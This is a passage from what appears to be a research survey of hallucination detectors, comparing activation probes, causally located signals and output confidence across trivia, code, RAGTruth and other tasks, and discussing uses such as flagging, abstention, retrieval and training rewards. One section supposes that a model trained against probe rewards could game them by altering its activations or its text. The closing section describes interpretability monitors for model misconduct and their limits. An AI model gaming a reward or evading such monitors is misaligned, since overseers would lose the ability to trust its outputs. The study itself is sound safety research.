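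Huang and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, to make the answers after patching match the program's predictions as often as possible. The share of answers that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. Intervening worked best at the whole-number part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for the lower-bound check and layers 11 and 12 for the upper-bound check. High accuracy doesn't prove that the model normally stores the variable there, because a trained subspace can affect the answer through otherwise dormant parts of the network, as in Makelov and colleagues' example.

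### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Counterfactual simulation copies the variable from a new prompt into *k* prompts that the model is known to answer correctly, and counts how often the result is as expected:

score = (answers that match the high-level model's prediction) / k

Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether an item that costs ₤9 is between ₤3 and ₤7. If it used its usual comparison, its upper-bound check must have come out true. Researchers copy that check into 16 dollar prompts whose item is too expensive, which should then switch their answers from "no" to "yes". If only four switch, the score is 0.25, which suggests that the original "yes" did not come from the usual comparison. If 15 switch, the score is 0.94. This method would miss an error in which the model clearly but wrongly computed the check as true, because that error would also get a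 high score.

The expected value can come from the model's answer, as in this example, or from the prompt. Taking it from the prompt is of little use when nobody knows the answer in advance, because a rule that can compute both checks from the prompt can also compute the right answer.

Value probing is cheaper because it doesn't require extra runs with patched activations. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the subspace, using only prompts the model answered correctly. The score is the probability of the most likely value:

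score = max over values v of P(V = v | activation)

If the classifier gives "true" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.97. A score of 0.55 means the activation lies close to the boundary between the two values, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. An ordinary correctness probe, by contrast, needs examples of wrong answers to train on.

### Ten changes to the prompts

Besides the price task, Huang and colleagues used the two-name task, questions about which country a city is in, MMLU exam questions, and an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. They changed each task's prompts in two ways that made the model less accurate without changing the correct method of solving the task. Half of the answers in each test were wrong.

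Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC on eight of the ten changed sets, and its average was 13.8% above that of earlier methods. When the currency symbol changed in the price task, AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.627 for a correctness probe on the last prompt token, from 0.888 to 0.777 for value probing, and from 0.907 to 0.856 for counterfactual simulation.

How the patched answers were scored mattered as much as the method. The figures for counterfactual simulation come from a version that extracts the "yes" or "no" from the model's reply. A more general version, which uses the output token probabilities, fell from 0.790 to 0.624, no better than the last-token probe. Some of the robustness therefore depends on knowing what an answer to the task looks like.

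A fairer test of the hypothesis uses the same kind of probe in two places. The table gives the AUROC of correctness probes on the last prompt token and on the located variable, for the three tasks where these places differ.

| Task and prompts | Last token | Causal variable |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, original | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Prices, other currency | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Prices, typing errors | 0.840 | 0.862 |
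| Two names, original | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Two names, Chinese names | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| Two names, reworded | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| Cities, original | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Cities, template in another language | 0.808 | 0.910 |
| Cities, other examples | 0.858 | 0.917 |

The probes average 0.89 and 0.92 on the original prompts, and 0.70 and 0.81 on the changed ones. The probe on the causal variable did better in all six changed sets, which is good evidence that the location matters, not only the more elaborate scoring.

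The city task is the closest of the five tasks to factual hallucination. In one test, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model answered 89% of the questions correctly, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's AUROC fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

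### Where the advantage disappears

On the original MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, while the model's output confidence scored 0.810. The questions cover subjects from law to algebra, but the high-level model describes only how the language model picks a lettered option. Confidence also did better on longer Harry Potter passages, at 0.931 against 0.860. The causal methods all require a known mechanism, and researchers have no comparable high-level model for an arbitrary question about a person's birthday.

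Some features in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model could identify the city in a question correctly and still recall the wrong country. The city's identity would then strongly affect the answer but be of little use for predicting the error.

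The located features also help produce correct answers, which is different from causing hallucination. The detectors flag an answer when the mechanism behind correct answers seems not to have worked as usual. It remains open whether a feature that causes errors, such as a known-entity feature that keeps the model from declining to answer, would predict them better on new questions. Researchers could test this by comparing two kinds of features on new questions: those that reduce errors when suppressed, and those that predict errors equally well on familiar questions but don't reduce them when suppressed.

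### A test on computer code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both methods to another task. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then judged, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each program was correct. The detectors had to predict whether that verdict was right. For the two causal methods, the researchers located a six-dimensional subspace that controlled the verdict. They trained the detectors on programs in one programming language and tested them on new problems in other languages.

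| Detector | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on the whole activation | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

In Qwen, value probing beat the best non-causal detector by an average of 0.04 in a new language (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06). In gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. The causal methods had no advantage in either model at predicting whether the program itself was correct.

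Campos and colleagues also tried random six-dimensional subspaces in Qwen. These reached only 0.48 to 0.61 in new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the located subspace, so the located subspace's small size can't explain the gain. Intervening on the subspace was no better than reading it.

The results for gpt-oss show that a subspace can control the model's verdict without supporting accurate value probing in new languages. In layers 17 to 21, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict in 91 to 95% of cases, but value probing in new languages scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random subspaces. In layers 11 and 13, the swaps worked in only 54 to 64% of cases, but value probing scored 0.56 to 0.68.

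The detectors handled a change of benchmark less well than a change of language. When Campos and colleagues trained detectors on competition-style problems and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, every trained detector for Qwen's verdicts scored below 0.49, while confidence scored 0.55. In the opposite direction, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, well above the ordinary probe at 0.52 but close to confidence at 0.67.

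In Qwen, the causal methods did better mostly because they identified problems that the model often misjudges. Among programs for the same problem, all the trained detectors had an AUROC of about 0.62 in new languages. Even a causally located signal may therefore mostly measure how hard a problem is.

### How detectors without a causal test transfer

Vaddi and Vaddi tested each of their H-Neuron classifiers on all six subject areas in five models. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 in the area used for training to 0.563 in the others, losing more than three quarters of the advantage over guessing. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that these two areas share a kind of reasoning, but the shared format could also explain the result, since both tests are multiple choice.

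Some classifiers did far worse than guessing. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, a classifier trained on finding security flaws in code scored 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that the same neurons can predict errors in one area and correct answers in another. However, both tasks have only two answers. If a classifier detects when the model gives one of them, and that answer is usually wrong in one test and usually right in the other, its score will reverse even if the neurons have nothing to do with the error. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples.

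Transfer was better when every dataset asked for facts. Cavus and colleagues trained H-Neuron classifiers for Gemma 3 4B on trivia, biomedical or web questions, then tested each on the other kinds. The AUROC on these transfers ranged from 0.626 to 0.868 and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.83 on the training datasets. The classifier for web questions scored 0.809 on biomedical ones, although the classifiers for the two kinds of question used none of the same neurons. The poor transfer across Vaddi and Vaddi's six areas may therefore be due more to differences in task than to differences in subject.

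*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes transfer poorly between tasks, and that sparse probes for different tasks rely on almost entirely different entries of the activation vector. This lack of overlap does not by itself show that the mechanisms are separate because, as the biomedical example shows, two sparse probes can use different entries and still detect a similar signal.

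Probes for the truth of supplied statements can also fail systematically. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0. They had learned something that reverses when a statement contains "not". Probes from middle layers transferred well to negated statements, but those layers could not have been picked out by accuracy on the training task.

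*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophancy did not transfer to those types, and probes trained on one kind of lying fell to about 0.28. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction may exist even if training on a single dataset does not find it.

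### Removing shortcuts from the training data

Better training data can improve transfer without any causal test. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2024) found that error detectors had limited transfer between datasets. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues suspected that probes were relying on features such as answer length. They added "True" or "False" after each of a model's own answers and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was correct. Every answer, right or wrong, appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not predict the label from the answer's length or the added word alone.

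Bhandari and colleagues trained these probes on TriviaQA, in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and tested them on two other sets of questions. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. Across the three models and two sets, it averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for probes trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels, which did better in only one of the six tests. The labels may not explain the whole gain, because the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. The gain is about as large as the one from causal localisation in Qwen's code verdicts, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

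The signal that transferred was not confined to a few directions. Bhandari and colleagues kept only the directions in which Gemma's activations varied most and retrained the probe. With 16 directions, it still scored 0.68 on HaluEval but was no longer significantly better than guessing on PopQA, which covers obscure subjects. With 256 directions, it scored 0.66 on PopQA. A small subspace may be enough for a task with a simple yes-or-no variable but leave out much of what predicts errors about rare facts.

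### Near-random results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a set of answers written from retrieved documents, in which human experts marked unsupported claims. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) used 500 of its examples to compare 22 detectors, most of which read the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They report that every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and conclude that none was significantly better than guessing.

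Their detailed results don't fully agree with this summary. One detector, which measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers, is listed with an AUROC of 0.78, and another with 0.39. Most of the others scored close to 0.5, including supervised probes that reached 0.91 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several subject areas. But ReDeEP, tested on other models, did much better on answers written from retrieved documents. The RAGTruth result casts doubt on these detectors in this setup, but it doesn't show that activations contain no signal of contextual hallucination.

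Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested how well one of their probes transferred between six datasets. They report an average AUROC of 0.50 on new datasets. However, the probe scored below 0.5 on three of the six even when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, so training it on those three can't show whether signals transfer. Their other main finding is that some datasets make detection look too easy. On the answers supplied with HaluEval, comparing word use in the right and wrong answers reached 0.98 without access to a model. When the model wrote its own answers, their probe fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

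### CausalGaze and the meaning of "intervention"

Some detectors use causal language for something other than an experiment on the language model. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, represent a text as a graph whose nodes are the hidden states of its tokens and whose edges are attention weights. A separate neural network reads the graph and predicts whether the text is a hallucination. Their "counterfactual intervention" changes the weights of the edges according to how strongly each one affects this detector's loss:

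sensitivity = |attention weight × gradient of the detector's loss|

If an edge has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 0.5, its sensitivity is 0.1. A small trained network then uses the weight and the sensitivity to strengthen or weaken the edge before the detector makes its prediction. The language model has already processed the text, and the procedure doesn't change its answer. A sensitive edge therefore affects the detector's prediction but may not have influenced the hallucination. The loss also depends on the true label, and Kong and colleagues don't explain how they compute the gradient for a new text whose label is unknown.

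Kong and colleagues trained CausalGaze on one dataset and tested it on three others. Its average F1 was 3.6% higher than that of HaluGNN, a similar detector with unmodified attention weights. F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a text, and they don't report AUROC for this test, so part of the gain could come from a threshold that suits the new datasets better. On the training datasets, the gain in AUROC was sometimes negligible. With Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, for example, CausalGaze scored 0.8805 and HaluGNN 0.8803.

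Replacing the gradients with random numbers usually lowered F1, so the gradients seem to help the detector ignore irrelevant edges. But Kong and colleagues made this comparison only on the training datasets. To test whether the selected edges are causes, they would have to block those attention paths in the language model and check whether its answers change more than when they block random paths. Repeating that test on another dataset would show whether the same kinds of edge matter there too.

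## Which uses of a detector need a causal signal

Whether a hallucination detector has to measure a cause of the error depends on how people use its score. Prediction alone can be enough, just as a ship's captain can act on a barometer reading even though the barometer doesn't cause storms.

| Use | What the signal must do | Must it affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging answers for review | rank wrong answers above right ones | no |
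| Abstaining | the same, with a threshold that suits the error rate | no |
| Looking something up | predict when outside information will help | no |
| Rewarding answers in training | keep ranking answers correctly while the model learns to score higher | no |
| Correcting an answer by steering | move the answer towards the right one when researchers change it | yes |
| Explaining an error | change the error when researchers change it | yes |

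In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, abstaining on the obscure ones prevented 300 errors but also lost 200 right answers. A system that abstains whenever the feature is active gets this result whether the feature causes errors, prevents them or only accompanies them, because it withholds the answer without changing the feature.

### Probes and output confidence

Any signal that ranks answers well is enough for flagging, including the probabilities a model already produces. Roy and colleagues compared their probes with output confidence, computed from the answer's token probabilities and adjusted for length. The table gives the AUROC on their 500 trivia questions.

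| Model | Output confidence | Probe, best of five positions | Probe, before the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.645 | 0.677 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.575 | 0.583 | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.730 | 0.705 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.761 | 0.660 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.752 | 0.671 | 0.630 |

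Confidence did better than the probes in every model with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.02 to 0.10. (The paper's abstract gives larger gaps than its table.) The comparison favours the probes because it uses the best of five token positions for each, but 500 questions are few for training a probe.

Probes can do much better with more training data and longer answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long, detailed answers about subjects such as biology and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity (a name, date or citation) as supported or not. The researchers trained probes on about 25,000 answers to score every token as the model wrote it. They gave each entity the highest score among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits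 in "born in 2002".

They also trained probes together with LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights that improve detection but can alter what the model writes. The table compares both kinds of probe with the best of three uncertainty measures.

| Model and task | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, long answers | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
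| Llama-3.3-70B, long answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trivia | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The probes' lead was largest on long answers. One likely reason is that a long answer can phrase the same fact in many ways, so a token can have a low probability even when the model's confidence in the fact is high. On trivia, the smaller model's token entropy still beat the linear probe.

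A probe may also detect something visible in the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's score to these features improved detection, so the probe contributed some information that the features lacked.

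The probes in Obeso and colleagues' study also worked on answers written by other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The activations the probes read could not have caused those errors, but they were still good enough for flagging them.

A flag's usefulness depends on the number of false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported entities, the LoRA probe for the 70B model caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them false, the probe would flag about 22, including 14 of the false ones, and miss the other six. The true figures are uncertain because the labels also contain errors. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

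### Warning before the first token

A probe can read a model's activations after the model has processed the question but before it has written anything. A system could then search for a source or decline to answer without first generating a bad answer. Roy and colleagues consider this the main advantage of probes over output confidence, which can't be measured until the model has generated an answer.

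The early signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.630 in Qwen2.5-7B. Roy and colleagues tested whether the signal was stronger before the first token than four tokens later, and found a significant difference in two of seven models. Only the difference in Pythia-1.4B survives correction for multiple tests. But an early warning is useful if it is better than the other predictions available at that point, even if the signal is stronger later.

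Roy and colleagues did not make that comparison. The model computes probabilities for the first token at the same moment, so a system could measure their entropy before showing the user anything. Another alternative is a classifier that reads only the question, like the one Seo and colleagues built. Vankadaru and colleagues' medical probes also read the last prompt token and had a higher AUROC than Roy and colleagues' early signal, but they may have relied largely on recognising the dataset.

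An early warning matters most when users see the text as the model writes it, or when generating an answer takes a lot of compute. Otherwise, a system can generate the whole answer, check the model's confidence in it, and withhold it if that confidence is low.

### Abstaining and looking things up

Obeso and colleagues tried abstention on SimpleQA, stopping the model as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered. But reducing hallucination by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct answers, and Obeso and colleagues consider the method not yet reliable enough for production. A causal signal would not prevent this loss unless it also separated right answers from wrong ones better.

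A search can supply a fact the model lacks. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search and write reports, describes searches triggered by a low-probability token, disagreement between models or languages, or internal states that indicate low confidence. Huang notes that waiting for a complete draft gives the search more information than a single upcoming sentence would, but the draft also contains more unsupported assumptions.

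Searching doesn't always fix a wrong answer and can spoil a right one. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding retrieved text to every maths problem often made performance worse, while letting the model decide when to search improved accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on grade-school problems and 6.4 points on competition problems. The best trigger therefore predicts whether searching will help, rather than whether the model will make an error. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict this benefit. On trivia questions, its predictions improved most over the first few generated tokens, so it may be worth waiting for those tokens before deciding whether to search.

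### Detectors as training rewards

Reinforcement learning changes a model so that its outputs earn a higher reward. If the reward comes from a detector that associates hallucination with specific claims, the model may learn to be vague instead of accurate. Training can therefore break a correlation that was good enough for flagging hallucinations.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to deal with its own false claims. The procedure has four steps:

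1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, a separate prompt asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Both learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search.
4. Reinforcement learning favours replies with a high probe score that are also readable and on topic.

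The complete system, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Ten points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and another 13 came from retracting or correcting claims it had already made. The remaining 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which reduced errors in the rest of the text.

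Training accounted for only part of the improvement. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by about as much as the trained model did when its corrections were kept out of the text (31%). The main benefit of using probes in training was their lower cost. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search.

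The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply learned to say less. Inserting corrections lowered the number to 59.1. Results on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

A model could exploit a probe by changing its activations without improving its text, or by writing text that the probe wrongly scores as correct. Prasad and colleagues blocked the first by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's replies. The activations behind the reward therefore could not have caused anything in those replies. Freezing the copy doesn't block the second, but by Gemini's grading, the share of successful retractions and corrections rose during training, so the probes were still rewarding real improvements.

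They also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. When the probes chose the best of 32 replies, the share of successful corrections and retractions was about the same with these activations as with the frozen copy's. The probes that find false claims, which the training did not use as a reward, had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 on the trained model. Without the same measurement from before training, it is unclear whether these probes became less accurate.

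This is good evidence that a correlational reward can survive 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still expose a weakness. Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so its consistent mistakes could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers audited labels by hand.

### Steering and explaining

Steering changes the signal, so it can work only if the signal affects later parts of the model. Roy and colleagues steered with directions that could predict errors, but this did not correct any errors.

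Questions with only two possible answers are an exception, because knowing that one answer is wrong is enough to give the right one, whereas knowing that a birthday is invented doesn't reveal the true one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model always answered "YES". A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the model's own logit margin between "YES" and "NO". Raising the margin required for a "YES" increased accuracy from 50% to 81% without changing the model's activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

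To explain an error, researchers need to show that the answer would have been different without the proposed cause. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) illustrates why a feature's description isn't enough. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, two features were active on the same token, and both seemed to represent green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature mattered for a question about the numerical code that web pages use for green.

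The Anthropic researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked which feature in each group would change the answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the tokens each feature promoted and the later features it influenced. Descriptions can therefore suggest which features to test, but they predict the effects too poorly to replace testing.

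### When a correlation breaks

There is good reason to want a causal account even when a use doesn't strictly require one. People who know only that a signal correlates with errors can't predict when the correlation will fail. Someone who has used a barometer only on the coast might carry it up a mountain and expect a storm in fine weather, unless they know that air pressure falls with altitude and correct for the climb.

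Someone who relies on a barometer needs to know why its reading falls before a storm, but the barometer doesn't have to cause storms. Similarly, if developers know that a detector works by responding to rare names, they can expect it to miss false claims about famous people, even if the feature it uses has no effect on the answer. This is more a reason to study why a detector works than to use only features that cause errors. The evidence on new kinds of input fits this view, since signals located by causal methods transferred better in some tests but not in others.

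A detector's performance can also drop while the correlation it relies on still holds. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that read the activations of a separate observer model to find unsupported answers in RAGTruth. Their AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, far above the near-random results that Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported for most detectors on that dataset. The usual threshold of 0.5 worked well across the whole dataset, where 34.9% of answers were hallucinated. But for two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers, F1 at this threshold fell to about 0.40.

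A detector's precision and F1 can fall just because the model makes fewer errors. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and falsely flags 20% of right ones. If 35% of answers are wrong, 68% of its flags are correct and its F1 is 0.74. If 10% are wrong, only 31% of its flags are correct and its F1 is 0.44. A detector that reads a cause of the errors would show the same drop if it had these detection and false-alarm rates.

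Developers can catch many such changes by regularly checking the detector on a labelled sample of real answers, and can then adjust the threshold. This works less well for rare or sudden changes, because errors may do harm before anyone has labelled enough examples. Understanding why the detector works is most valuable in those cases.

### Monitors in production

AI companies already use internal signals for monitoring, mainly to detect misconduct rather than false facts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely towards research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

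One of Anthropic's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. According to Lindsey, Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

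Anthropic's team also investigates why models misbehave, which requires causal evidence. One of its tools is the natural language autoencoder, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked the tool's findings with independent methods when they used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.
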